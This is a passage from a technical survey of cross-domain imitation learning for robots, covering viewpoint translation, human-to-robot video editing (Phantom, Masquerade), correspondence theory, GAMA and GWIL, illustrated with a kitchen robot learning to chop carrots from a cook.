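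Neither experiment gave the robot much chance to exploit its reward model. In RoboReward, training lasted 6,000 steps, or about 86 full-length attempts, and the robot could only choose among movements that a policy trained on demonstrations already tended to produce. ReWiND penalised the robot for moving far from its original policy. Pan and colleagues' proxies often failed only once the agents became capable enough, so good results after an hour of restricted practice don't show that a reward model would stay reliable under longer or less restricted training. A stronger learner could find and exploit errors like the false 5 out of 5 for the closed drawer.

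*Large Reward Models* (2026) cites two newer models, Robometer, which learns by comparing whole attempts, and Dream2Reward, which learns from successful demonstrations alone. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes a system that checks each requirement in the instruction separately and can decline to give a usable reward. In one example, a robot had to move a box with one arm while keeping the other arm still. The system found no sign that the box had moved, but couldn't tell whether the other arm had stayed still, so it marked its score of 0 as unfit for training. In another example, it gave full marks for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and ignored tidiness because the instruction hadn't mentioned it. By the same rule, a robot told only to chop the carrot would lose no marks for also cutting the tomato.

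## Translating a demonstration into the learner's view

A learner can also predict what the demonstration would have looked like from its own position and learn from that prediction. A good prediction is close to a first-person recording, so the learner can use methods that need a shared viewpoint. The kitchen robot would turn a video shot from across the counter into one that looks as if it were shot from above its gripper, with the gripper in place of the cook's hand. D3IL did this kind of translation when it generated images of the learner's robot.

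### Predicting the same moment from another camera

Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Imitation from Observation*, trained a translator on demonstrations recorded in many contexts. A context is whatever can differ between two recordings of the same task, such as camera position, background and object placement. Each training example pairs demonstrations i and j from different contexts. The translator receives frame t of i and the first frame of j, and predicts frame t of j. In the kitchen, it might receive an image of a half-cut carrot filmed from the left and one of an uncut carrot filmed from the right, and have to produce an image of the half-cut carrot from the right.

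The model has four parts:

- The source encoder, Enc₁, turns frame t of demonstration i into features z₁.
- The context encoder, Enc₂, turns the opening frame of demonstration j into features z₂.
- The translator combines z₁ and z₂ into z₃, the features of the predicted frame.
- The decoder, Dec, turns z₃ into an image.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors, where oₜʲ is the real frame t of demonstration j:

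L_trans = ‖Dec(z₃) − oₜʲ‖²

L_rec = ‖Dec(Enc₁(oₜʲ)) − oₜʲ‖²

L_align = ‖z₃ − Enc₁(oₜʲ)‖²

L_trans makes the predicted image match the real one. L_rec makes the features keep enough information to rebuild a frame. L_align makes the translated features agree with the features of the real frame. This matters for the reward because the learner's images will go through Enc₁ and the demonstrations through the translator, and a distance between the two outputs is meaningless unless both are the same kind of features.

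When the robot starts to learn, its own camera supplies the opening frame, and the model translates every demonstration into the robot's context. The reward at step t is

R = −‖Enc₁(oₜ) − z̄ₜ‖² − w ‖oₜ − ōₜ‖²

Here oₜ is the robot's current image, z̄ₜ and ōₜ are the averages of the translated features and translated images, and w is a small weight. The image term is there because Enc₁ was trained only on successful demonstrations, so it tends to give any image features close to an expert's, even when the arm is nowhere near its target. Comparing pixels catches some of these mistakes. Averaging could cause trouble if demonstrators used different strategies. For example, if some went left around an obstacle and others went right, the average path would go through it.

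Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: reaching for a target, pushing a can, sweeping balls into a dustpan and striking a ball. They trained a separate translator for each task on between 894 and 4,500 videos. The learner practised for 1.25 million samples and learned all four tasks. GAIL and the 2017 method of Stadie and colleagues both had a success rate of 0%, and features from a standard image-recognition network helped only with sweeping. However, the test suited the 2017 method badly, because that method assumes one demonstrator domain and one learner domain, and here the context varied from one demonstration to the next.

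A real seven-jointed arm then learned to push a cylinder, sweep up paper or almonds, and ladle almonds into a pan, using 60 to 135 videos of a person doing each task. On average, it got 66% of the almonds into the pan. Rewarding the robot for reaching the right final joint angles also worked well for sweeping paper, but not for ladling, where the arm could turn the ladle too early and still end up in the right position.

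These experiments show translation between viewpoints but not between bodies, because the person and the robot used the same tool and the researchers cropped the videos to hide differences between their arms. The training pairs are also hard to collect, because the demonstrations have to come from several contexts and match in time. If one cook is halfway through cutting the carrot at frame 30 and another is still picking up the knife, the model trains on a wrong answer.

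### Two maps and a round trip

Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations*, did without matched pairs by learning two maps at once. The map ψ translates the demonstrator's states into the learner's, and φ translates them back. As in GAIfO, a discriminator compares pairs of successive states, so ψ has to produce transitions that look like the learner's own. The maps also have to be cycle-consistent, which means that translating a state and then translating it back should return the original. Training therefore reduces

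‖φ(ψ(s)) − s‖²

for the demonstrator's states, and does the same in the other direction for the learner's. Unlike XIRL's round trip between videos, this one goes through two learned maps.

Cycle consistency shows that a translation is reversible, but a wrong translation can be reversible too. If each domain has ten states, there are 3,628,800 one-to-one maps between the domains, and all of them are cycle-consistent. The discriminator rules out most of these, but it can't rule out a wrong map that preserves the pattern of movement.

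Suppose a state records only whether the knife is up or down, and both the cook and the robot alternate between the two. A map could translate "up" as "down" and "down" as "up". The translated knife would still spend half its time in each position and make only the transitions that the robot makes, and translating twice would return the original. But a robot that followed this map would raise its knife whenever the cook lowered theirs. Raychaudhuri and colleagues describe a similar failure in which the map pairs the beginning of a task with its end. Whether a correct map exists at all depends on the structure of the two decision processes.

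The remedy is to compare how near each state is to the end of its recording. A state at step t of a recording with H steps gets the label γ^(H−t), so with γ = 0.9 the final state gets 1 and a state 20 steps earlier gets 0.12. Two networks learn to predict these labels, one in each domain, and training penalises the squared difference between a state's label before and after translation. Translating one of those two states into the other would add a penalty of (1 − 0.12)² ≈ 0.77. The remedy helps much less with repetitive movement. If the recording starts with the knife up and ends with it down, the average label for "up" is 0.9 times the average for "down", and the penalty for swapping them is at most 0.01.

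The table gives the learner's reward as a fraction of the expert's, averaged over ten runs. CycleGAN, the image-translation method that this kind of cycle consistency comes from, is a baseline.

| Difference between demonstrator and learner | CycleGAN | Without the time labels | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| View turned by 180°, reaching | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| View turned by 180°, tracing a letter | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
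| Doubled friction | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Three-jointed arm → two-jointed arm | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Six-legged ant → four-legged ant | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Four-legged ant → cheetah | 0.80 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

The time labels helped in every case, though the results without them varied a lot between runs. All of these agents are simulated. The maps work on joint states instead of images, so the "view" is a rotated set of coordinates.

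The method also needs recordings of both agents doing simpler "proxy" tasks well, such as reaching for other targets. It can then translate a demonstration of a new task, infer the actions with an inverse dynamics model and clone the resulting behavior. Someone would have to teach the kitchen robot several easier jobs before it could learn to chop from the cook.

### Turning a person into a robot

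*AVID* (Smith, Dhawan and colleagues, 2019) used CycleGAN to translate videos of a person into images of a robot arm. The training images didn't need to be paired. The human images showed demonstrations and some aimless movement, while the robot images showed only random movement. The researchers sometimes put a cup in the robot's gripper so that CycleGAN had examples of a robot holding one. They assumed that the human and robot images correspond one to one, and made this plausible by filming from similar angles.

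AVID uses only a few translated frames, which a person picks to mark the end of each stage: the cup in the gripper, the cup in the coffee machine, the gripper at the button. For each stage, a classifier learns to recognise that stage's translated images, and the logarithm of its output is the reward. The robot practises one stage at a time. When the classifier's output indicates success, a person presses a key to confirm or reject it, and the rejected attempts become new training examples.

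| Method | What it learns from | Coffee | Cup from drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | Human video | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Cloning with inferred actions | The whole translated video | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Cloning with inferred actions | Video of the robot under remote control | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Behavioural cloning | Robot video and recorded actions | 9/10 | 4/10 |

The translated images contain visible errors, including a displaced gripper and a deformed cup. Smith and colleagues partly blame such errors for the failure of cloning from whole translated videos. But the same algorithm also failed with real videos of the robot, so bad translations can't be the only cause. AVID's success also depended on a person judging whether each stage had succeeded. This took little effort, with 131 key presses for the coffee task and 126 for the cup task. In the coffee task, success meant stopping within 5 cm above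 the button, from where a programmed movement could press it.

### Drawing the robot in

CycleGAN has to learn what the robot looks like from examples, but engineers usually have a 3D model of their robot and can simply draw it. Lepert, Fang and Bohg (2025), in *Phantom*, edit each frame of a human demonstration in four steps:

1. A hand-pose model locates 21 points on the hand, and a depth camera corrects their distance from the lens.
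2. The software converts the hand pose into a gripper pose. The gripper goes midway between the tips of the thumb and index finger, and its opening is the distance between them.
3. An inpainting model replaces the person's arm with a plausible background.
4. A renderer draws the robot with its gripper in the calculated pose, leaving out any part that an object should hide.

The edited video has no recorded actions, so the method treats the gripper pose in the next frame as the action for the current one. Ordinary behavioural cloning can then learn a policy from the video without a reward function, practice or robot demonstrations. When the real robot runs the policy, the software draws the virtual robot over the real one in the images so that they look like the training data.

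With about 300 demonstrations per task, the robot picked up and placed a book in 92% of trials, stacked cups in 72%, rotated a box in 72% and tied a rope round a cleat in 64%. When sweeping six pieces of rubbish, it got at least one into the dustpan in 80% of trials but more than four in only 40%. Policies failed every trial when trained on unedited video or on video with the arm blacked out and a red line drawn along it.

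In another sweeping task, the robot succeeded in 84% of trials in a lounge that appeared in none of the 950 training videos. Success fell to 76% with a crude inpainting tool and to 60% with the arm simply blacked out. Drawing in the robot therefore seems to matter more than having a clean background.

Lepert and colleagues also compared human and robot demonstrations of sweeping in a single scene. Training on 100 demonstrations gave a success rate of 88% when they came from a remote-controlled robot and 64% when they came from edited human video. With 300 human demonstrations, the rate rose to 84%. Each rate comes from 25 trials, which is too few to confirm the difference at 100 demonstrations, but the results suggest that extra human videos can make up for their lower precision.

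Phantom handles differences in the body's appearance but not in viewpoint, while context translation does the opposite. Phantom therefore needs the camera in roughly the same place for the person and the robot. The demonstrator also has to hold everything between thumb and index finger, an unnatural grip for tools such as a kitchen knife.

### Videos that nobody made for robots

*Masquerade* (Lepert, Fang and Bohg, 2025) applies the same editing to EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of head-camera videos of people doing their normal kitchen work. These videos have no depth measurements, so the hand's estimated distance from the camera is too unreliable to serve as an action. Masquerade instead trains a vision network on 675,000 edited frames to predict where in the image the grippers will go next. The policy then learns motor commands from 50 real robot demonstrations per task, while the vision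 network keeps training on the edited videos.

Masquerade scored 74% on average across three two-armed tasks, each tested in three unfamiliar scenes, while policies with other vision networks scored about 12%. Each subtask earns a third of the credit, so these scores are higher than the percentage of tasks completed. Training on the same videos without the drawn robot lowered the score sharply. In a pot-stacking test, the score rose from 2% when policy training included no edited video to 26% with a tenth of the edited video, 47% with half and 68% with all of it.

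The same pipeline can produce unrealistic images. *Robotizing Human Videos with Physically Consistent Interactions* (Cheng, He and Zhu, 2026) shows Masquerade's edit of a clip in which a person uses a knife on a chopping board. The grippers drawn into the clip hold neither the knife nor the board, yet the carrot would still fall into slices because the person cut it in the original video.

### Contact, depth and impossible movements

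Contact errors occur because a hand's pose doesn't show exactly what it is touching. A person can hold a knife with the whole palm while the midpoint between thumb and index finger is in empty air. Editing can also introduce false contact. To prevent slipping, Phantom treats the smallest 20% of gripper openings in each recording as fully closed, so the gripper would still close in a demonstration where the person only pushed something.

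Cheng and colleagues estimate which parts of the hand touch the object, then reduce them to one point on the thumb's side and one on the opposite side, where a two-fingered gripper could hold the object. If they detect no contact, they use the fingertips instead, which could still produce a false grasp. *DexStitch* (2026), which is for robots with hands instead of grippers, estimates contact separately for each finger.

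Depth errors can make the robot appear in front of objects that should hide it. If a carrot is 50 cm from the camera and the far side of the gripper is 52 cm away, the carrot should cover that side, but a 3 cm error in the estimated depth can reverse the order. Phantom measures depth, Masquerade ignores it, and Cheng and colleagues estimate it from the image after removing the hand, then hide every part of the gripper that lies behind something in the scene.

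They tested both corrections on four simulated tasks, with the same human videos and 50 robot demonstrations per task. The table gives average success rates for one of the two vision networks they tried, with 100 trials per task and scene.

| Training data | Familiar scene | Scene with added clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 42.25% | 16.50% |
| With Masquerade's edited videos | 65.50% | 23.50% |
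| With both corrections | 68.00% | 45.75% |
| Without the contact correction | 70.75% | 30.25% |
| Without the depth correction | 66.25% | 35.75% |

The corrections helped a lot in clutter but made little difference in the familiar scene, where the robot did slightly better without the contact correction. This makes sense if the edited videos mainly teach the vision network what to attend to, while the robot demonstrations teach the grasp. On a real robot, the corrected videos raised successful sponge pickups in clutter from 5 out of 10 to 8, but in the uncluttered scene the robot picked up a box 4 times out of 10 with or without them. Cheng and colleagues attribute the poor box results to the single camera, which gave too little information about depth.

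The drawn robot can also make movements that the real one can't. A renderer places the arm wherever the hand went, and the pan rises because a person lifted it, even if the real robot is too weak to lift it. Masquerade discards frames that require a pose the robot's joints can't reach, but Lepert and colleagues warn that a robot following a person's path may still hit things that the human hand avoided. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a newer system, EgoEngine, that adds feasibility constraints when it generates the robot's video and actions.

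### Generating the whole video

A robot drawn into a video often looks pasted on, with the wrong lighting. *Bridging the Embodiment Gap* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a video-generation model to produce the robot's movements and surroundings together. One encoder summarises the task from a written description and the paths of the hand and object, and another summarises the body from a picture of the hand or gripper. Training minimises the information the two summaries share. The model learns by reconstructing ordinary videos, so it needs no matched human and robot recordings. To translate a demonstration, the system combines the person's task summary with the robot's body summary, much as D3IL swaps behaviour and domain features.

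The videos looked more realistic than Phantom's on most of the measures Li and colleagues used. Without their additions, the same video model tended to draw a humanoid hand where the gripper should be. But a realistic video can still show an impossible grasp, and since the task summary contains the path of the person's hand, the robot may have to follow a path that suits only a human arm. There is little evidence that these videos help a robot. On one simulated grasping task, a policy trained on them had a prediction error of 0.189, compared with 0.201 for a rival method, and Li and colleagues report no success rates.

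### Giving the person the robot's gripper

The survey describes one method, WARPED, that produces the view from the kitchen robot's own gripper, which none of these editing methods does. WARPED tracks the hand and object in a head-camera video and renders the scene as it would appear from a camera on the robot's wrist. *DUO Policy* (2026) also works in three dimensions. It turns the scene into a cloud of points, removes the person and adds a gripper, then gives the policy the same kind of cloud when the robot is at work.

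A simpler solution is to have the person hold a copy of the gripper with a camera attached. The wrist view is then nearly the same for the person and the robot, and the gripper's tracked movements supply the actions. However, the wrist camera shows little of the surrounding scene, so the shelf where a can belongs may be out of view until the gripper gets there.

*MV-UMI* (Rayyan, Abanes and colleagues, 2025) adds a third-person camera. Software removes the person from the camera's footage and fills the gap from a picture of the empty scene, but does not draw a robot in the person's place. Across three tasks, adding this view improved performance by about 47% on the parts that required knowledge of the wider scene, such as finding the one empty slot in a bottle rack.

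Policies trained with the person left in the third-person video achieved at most 10% of the full system's success rate. Rayyan and colleagues think these policies learned to follow the person's body, which predicts the gripper's movements well during training but is missing when the robot works alone. Maps of the image regions the network relied on support this explanation, since they highlighted the operator's hand or the robot's arm instead of the object.

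Policies trained with the person removed kept 80% of the full success rate even when the real robot was visible in the third-person view. Phantom's policies needed a drawn robot, perhaps because their only information about the gripper's position came from a single outside camera. In MV-UMI, the wrist camera supplies much of that information. But someone has to record every demonstration with the special gripper, which rules out cooking videos already posted online.

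## What must correspond between demonstrator and learner

A correspondence is a mapping that specifies which of the learner's states and actions match which of the demonstrator's. Lepert and colleagues wrote Phantom's correspondence by hand, including a rule that puts the gripper midway between the tips of the thumb and index finger. D3IL and the cycle-consistent translators learn theirs from data, which can work only if a suitable mapping exists and the data distinguish it from the wrong ones.

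### The correspondence problem

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, describe the problem for animals, robots and software. An imitator watches a demonstrator pass through a series of subgoals. Starting from a corresponding state, it must then find actions that its own body can carry out and that lead through corresponding subgoals.

The correspondence is ambiguous even between two people with the same kind of body. If a demonstrator raises her left arm, the person facing her could raise their own left arm or mirror her by raising the right. If she unwraps a chocolate without tearing the paper, the imitator might also have to keep the paper intact, or might only have to get at the chocolate. With different bodies, the mapping becomes more abstract. Dolphins trained to imitate people wiggle their pectoral fins when a person waves their forearms, and use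 their tails to copy leg movements.

Formally, a correspondence consists of two relations. Φ lists the pairs of states that correspond, and Ψ lists the pairs of action sequences that correspond. Writing xs for the state that results from carrying out the sequence s in state x, the relations must satisfy:

if (x, y) ∈ Φ and (s, t) ∈ Ψ, then (xs, yt) ∈ Φ

Under Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's definition, corresponding actions taken from corresponding states lead to corresponding states. The definition uses sequences because one agent may need several actions to do what the other does in one. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn studied this in *Imitation With ALICE* (2002), using chess pieces that imitate each other's walks across a board. When a queen moves one square forward, a knight needs three moves to reach the same square. A bishop can never reach it, because bishops stay on one colour. Either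 a different square has to count as equivalent, or the queen's square has no counterpart. The definition allows both, since a correspondence can be many-to-many and can leave states out.

The condition is easy to satisfy, though. If every state of the robot corresponds to every state of the cook, the condition holds whatever they do. To choose among correspondences, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn add an error measure d, which scores how different two matched steps are, and sum it over the behaviour. A robot that pushes the carrot through a fixed blade counts as imitating the cook well if d ignores actions, as does one that makes perfect chopping movements next to the carrot if d ignores states. They stress that the choice of d depends on an observer's point of view. Choosing d requires judging what matters in the task, and the engineer turned to demonstrations partly to avoid writing such judgements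 down.

### Two reward functions with nothing between them

Stadie and colleagues' 2017 definition of third-person imitation learning has one reward for the demonstrator, R_E, and another for the learner, R_L, but doesn't require the two to be related. Taken literally, it covers a robot that watches someone chop carrots and is then rewarded for washing dishes.

No method could solve the problem in that form. Suppose a method turns the recording into a deterministic policy π. Let R_L be −1 whenever the robot takes the action π would take, and 0 otherwise. Then π is the worst possible policy, even though the recording hasn't changed. Elsewhere in the paper, Stadie and colleagues say that the teacher and learner have the same goal, which is clearly what they intend. But when the two agents have different states and actions, "the same goal" needs a definition, and later researchers have proposed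 several.

### When one task reduces to another

*Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2020) links the demonstrator's and learner's tasks through their optimal behaviour. A state-action pair is optimal if some optimal policy visits that state and takes that action there. The function O(s, a) equals 1 for optimal pairs and 0 for all others. The paper assumes that taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, written P(s, a).

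A reduction from the learner's MDP to the demonstrator's is a pair of maps, φ for states and ψ for actions, with three properties:

- If O_E(φ(s), ψ(a)) = 1, then O_L(s, a) = 1. Whatever translates into good behaviour for the demonstrator is good behaviour for the learner.
- Every state and every action in the demonstrator's optimal pairs is the translation of at least one of the learner's.
- If (φ(s), ψ(a)) is optimal for the demonstrator, then P_E(φ(s), ψ(a)) = φ(P_L(s, a)). Acting and then translating gives the same state as translating and then acting.

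The maps can merge states and actions. Suppose a cook's knife is either up or down, and the cook can switch its position or leave it. The robot has the same knife, two motors that can each move it, and a lamp that turns on or off every second time the knife moves, so the robot has four states and the cook has two. A reduction can ignore the lamp and translate both "switch with the left motor" and "switch with the right motor" as "switch".

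With a reduction, the robot can use the cook's policy directly. It translates its current state with φ, looks up what the cook would do there, and converts the answer into one of its own actions with a map g that picks any action whose translation is the cook's:

π_L = g ∘ π_E ∘ φ

Kim and colleagues proved that if the policy π_E is optimal for the demonstrator, then the policy π_L is optimal for the learner. The robot needs no reward function and no practice, but it needs the cook's policy, so the recordings have to include actions.

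Two MDPs are "alignable" if either one reduces to the other, but the theorem covers only a learner that reduces to the demonstrator. In the kitchen, the cook is more likely to reduce to the robot, because the cook's hand can do more than the robot's gripper. The first property then ensures only that what is good for the robot is good for the cook. For example, the cook may have two equally good ways to hold a carrot, one of which may translate into a grip that drops it.

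The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that every policy keeps returning to every state. The second assumption rules out any task in which the agent can stand still, including the lamp task, though Kim and colleagues call it weak and give walking as an example. Unless the state resets with each new carrot, it also rules out chopping, because a cut carrot never becomes whole again.

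### Why one task isn't enough

A reduction for one task can be wrong for the next. The map that swaps "up" and "down", which passed the cycle-consistency check, is also a reduction if the task is just to keep the knife moving. The swap doesn't affect that task, because the cook's action is "switch" in both positions. But if the next task is to lift the knife and hold it up, a robot using that map will lower the knife and hold it against the board.

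Demonstrations of the second task by both agents would have exposed the error, because the swapped map is not a reduction for that task. Kim and colleagues therefore assume access to recordings of both agents doing a set of other tasks well, and look for maps that work for all of them. They leave open how to choose a small set of tasks that would determine the map. Adding a task can rule out maps but never add any, and the remaining maps are still not guaranteed to suit the target task.

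Their algorithm, GAMA (Generative Adversarial MDP Alignment), searches for the maps in four steps:

1. For each practice task, it clones the demonstrator's policy from the demonstrator's recordings.
2. It combines that policy with the current maps to get a policy for the learner, and adjusts the maps so that this policy chooses the actions in the learner's own recordings.
3. It uses a learned model of the learner's dynamics to predict the next state, then translates the whole transition into the demonstrator's domain. A discriminator compares it with real transitions there, and the maps train to make the two indistinguishable.
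4. For a new task, it clones the demonstrator's policy and combines it with the finished maps.

On three pairs of simple agents for which the right answer was known, GAMA's state maps had 17.3 times less error on average than the best rival's. Several rivals had to match recordings frame by frame, which worked poorly because some demonstrations were twice as long as others. GAMA also transferred skills between two-jointed and three-jointed arms, which Kim and colleagues call only "weakly alignable" because the three properties don't hold exactly. The method therefore works in some cases its theory doesn't cover, at least in simulation, but the theory doesn't show how far this extends.

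In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) object that methods that rely on practice tasks, such as GAMA and Raychaudhuri and colleagues' method, cannot imitate an expert nobody has recorded before or transfer a skill to a new robot.

### A camera that hides part of the scene

Kim and colleagues claim that two views of the same agent always give MDPs that match one to one, because at any moment each state in one view has a partner in the other. This is true by construction in their main viewpoint experiments, where the states are coordinates of the arm's joints and a formula converts them to the second view. For example, turning the view by 180 degrees changes the point (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which loses no information.

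In these experiments, the 2017 method worked at a 30-degree offset and failed at 180 degrees. The larger offset alone may not explain the failure, because the 180-degree test also changed the task from reaching to tracing letters at speed.

A real camera can lose information. If the cook's hand hides the blade from a camera across the counter, the picture is the same whether or not the knife has gone through the carrot.

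| What the robot can see from above | What it should do | Picture from across the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Knife up | Lower it | Knife up |
| Knife down, carrot uncut | Press | Knife down |
| Knife down, carrot cut | Lift | Knife down |

The two "knife down" states share one picture, in which the cook sometimes presses and sometimes lifts. Both actions therefore count as good behaviour for that picture. A reduction would require both to be good in each of the robot's two states, but lifting the knife from an uncut carrot is not good. A robot that used this mapping would press and lift at random.

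If the hidden detail had been a magnet on the far side of the fridge, merging the two states would have done no harm. The robot's task would still reduce to the one in the recording, although the match would no longer be one to one. The claim therefore needs the condition that each view shows the whole state. For imitation, it is enough that the demonstrator's view shows everything that determines the right action.

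Earlier frames sometimes provide information that the current one hides. If cutting through a carrot always takes three frames, a state that includes the last three frames is enough to tell a cut carrot from an uncut one. If thicker carrots take longer to cut, three frames are not enough, and the engineer needs another camera.

### Comparing distances within each domain

Fickinger and colleagues designed their method, GWIL, to work without practice tasks. Ordinary optimal transport needs a distance between a state of the cook and a state of the robot, and none exists if one is a list of finger positions and the other a list of motor angles. GWIL uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares distances between the cook's states with distances between the robot's states. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the idea with two agents that each have three states in a line, where the spacing can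 match even if the states look nothing alike.

Let z and z′ be state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits, and w and w′ pairs that the learner visits. A coupling u(z, w) records how much of the demonstrator's time at z goes with the learner's time at w, and its totals have to agree with both occupancy measures. The squared distance between the two behaviours is

GW² = min over u of Σ | d_E(z, z′) − d_L(w, w′) |² u(z, w) u(z′, w′)

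where the sum runs over all choices of z, z′, w and w′. It is zero if the learner's behaviour can be laid over the demonstrator's so that all the internal distances agree.

Suppose the demonstrator moves along a line through the points 0, 1 and 3. The distances between successive points are 1 and 2, and the distance from start to end is 3. The table compares four learners by their positions alone, weighting each point equally.

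| Learner's path | Successive distances | Start to end | GW² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, −3 | 1, 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 |

The learner that goes to −3 gets a perfect score even if the task was to reach a target at 3, in the opposite direction.

The path 0, 2, 3 also scores perfectly, because it matches the demonstrator's path run backwards. Time stamps wouldn't help, since the time between two moments is the same in either direction. GWIL compares actions as well as states, which would detect the reversal in this example but not the walk to −3, where the steps are mirror images too. Actions also can't be compared when the demonstration is a video, because a video doesn't contain them.

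GWIL trains the learner by giving each step a reward equal to the negative of that step's share of the mismatch. On the path 0, 1, 2, the last point is too close to both of the others, so its penalty is 2/9 and theirs are 1/9 each. The learner collects an episode, computes the best coupling with a single demonstration, assigns these rewards and updates its policy.

Fickinger and colleagues proved when this works. They assume a distance-preserving map φ from the demonstrator's states to the learner's, and another, ψ, from the demonstrator's actions to the learner's, such that

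- R_E(s, a) = R_L(φ(s), ψ(a)), so matching behaviour earns matching reward;
- T_E(s′ | s, a) = T_L(φ(s′) | φ(s), ψ(a)), so matching actions have matching results;
- matching states are equally likely as starting points.

The equation between rewards adds the link that the 2017 definition lacks. Under these conditions, any policy that minimises the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to an optimal demonstrator is "isometric" to an optimal policy for the learner, meaning that a distance-preserving map takes one to the other.

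That is weaker than being optimal, because the walk to −3 is isometric to the walk to 3. On a line, a learner that starts at 0 can go wrong this way in only one direction, but on an open floor it could set off at any angle. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and report that training with different random seeds produces an optimal policy in practice. Someone still has to pick the successful run. Judging each run once is far less work than writing a reward for every step, but the judgement has to come from outside the demonstration.

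The last row of the table shows a different problem. The path 0, 0.5, 1.5 is a perfect half-size copy of the demonstration, as a robot with a short arm might produce, yet it scores worse than a full-size path with the wrong proportions. Measuring each agent's movements in its own arm lengths would fix this, but the theorem only assumes that suitable distances exist, and the engineer has to find them. It isn't obvious, for example, how many degrees of wrist rotation should equal a centimetre of knife travel. Fickinger and colleagues did get strong results with agents whose states had different numbers of dimensions, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

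### States with unknown labels

Even when a correspondence exists, finding it can take a lot of data. In *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation*, Zweig and Bruna (2020) studied how much data is needed in a setting that removes most of the other difficulties. The learner's world is an exact copy of the demonstrator's, with the same actions but with every state relabelled. The learner knows the transition probabilities of the original world and the demonstrator's whole policy. It lacks only the mapping between the old and new labels.

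One example is a video game on a new, brighter monitor. Every image looks different, but the game and its keys are the same. The learner gets recordings of the expert playing on the bright monitor, without the key presses, and is not allowed to play. If the recordings included the key presses, the learner could just copy them.

Zweig and Bruna's algorithm uses the pattern of movement between states:

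1. From the known policy and dynamics, it calculates how often each state follows each other state in the original, and what share of the time the demonstrator spends in each.
2. It counts the same things in the recordings.
3. In both, it drops every state with a share below a threshold t.
4. It turns the remaining tables into matrices and computes their singular vectors, which give each state a list of numbers that works like a fingerprint. It then pairs the states whose fingerprints agree.

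The pattern of transitions between states must identify each state unambiguously. Zweig and Bruna call a matrix "friendly" if its singular values all differ by at least α and the entries of each singular vector add up to more than β. If a demonstrator moves steadily round a ring of four states, its transition matrix fails this test. The ring looks the same after a quarter turn, so any of four relabellings would explain the recording. If the demonstrator always walks, the choice of labelling makes no difference. But if it jumps from state 1 and walks from the other three, always landing one place further round, the learner may jump from the wrong state.

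For friendly matrices, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's occupancy measure differs from the correct one by at most

2t|S| / (1 − γ)²

where |S| is the number of states. The length of recording this takes is a polynomial in 1/α, 1/β, 1/t and several other properties of the demonstrator's movement, and it depends on |S| only through a logarithm.

The error formula is very loose. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, it requires a threshold of five visits in a billion to keep the error below 0.1, although the average state gets one visit in a thousand. The result is more useful when every state's share of visits is above the threshold t, because the learner then recovers the demonstrator's policy exactly. For example, if the rarest of the 1,000 states gets one visit in 10,000, a threshold of one in 20,000 is enough.

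The learner needs many more trials if it can practise on the bright monitor but never gets a recording of the expert there. For example, a world might have two halves that are identical except for a coin in each. One coin lands heads with probability ½ + ε and the other with probability ½ − ε. The demonstrator always goes to the first coin. To imitate this, the learner has to work out which half is which, and it can only do so by flipping the coins. Zweig and Bruna proved that any algorithm needs a number of trials that grows as (1/ε²) log(1/δ). For ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000. With a recording of the expert in the new world, the learner would see at once which half the expert goes to.

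The kitchen robot's situation is closer to the unfavourable result than to the favourable one. The favourable result depends on a recording of correct behaviour in the learner's own world, as its own camera would show it, and third-person imitation is supposed to make such recordings unnecessary. The robot doesn't know the cook's policy or dynamics either. The lower bound applies only where near-symmetries affect what the demonstrator does, but kitchens have many of these, such as two identical drawers with only one holding the knives. Zweig and Bruna also consider exact relabelling "certainly too strict in general", since two real kitchens differ in more than their labels.

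### Adding up partial views

When one camera misses something, adding another can help. Klein and colleagues worked out when a set of incomplete views is enough. They describe each state-action pair by a list of d numbers called features, f(s, a), such as the number of carrot slices and the distance from the fingers to the blade. Camera v shows only A_v f(s, a), where A_v is a matrix that may drop or mix features. The learner watches each demonstration from one camera, then tries to match the demonstrator's average discounted features in every view.

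If the reward is linear, a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights, then the return is the same weighted sum of the average features. A learner that matches the demonstrator's averages in every camera view therefore earns exactly what the demonstrator earns, provided that Ā, the matrix formed by stacking all the cameras' matrices, has rank d. Rank d means that the cameras together determine all the features, even if no single camera does.

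When the match is imperfect, the loss in return depends on how different the cameras are. If the total mismatch across the views is below ε, and Ā has rank d, the learner's return differs from the demonstrator's by less than ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of Ā and the reward weights have length at most 1. For example, with two features and two cameras that each show one combination of them, σ is 1 if the combinations are at right angles. If they are only 10 degrees apart, σ is about 0.12, and the same mismatch can produce a gap in return about eight times as large. If both cameras show the same combination, the rank drops to 1, and matching the views does not constrain the combination at right angles to it.

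### When every camera agrees and the robot is wrong

The guarantee fails if the reward depends on a combination of features that no single camera shows. Suppose a side camera shows whether the knife is up (0) or down (1), and a front camera shows whether the fingers are on the carrot (0) or clear of it (1). The reward is 1 when the two numbers agree, because the cook should hold the carrot while the knife is up and let go before the knife comes down.

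| | Side camera: knife | Front camera: fingers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, half the time | 0 (up) | 0 (on the carrot) | 1 |
| Demonstrator, the other half | 1 (down) | 1 (clear) | 1 |
| Learner, half the time | 0 (up) | 1 (clear) | 0 |
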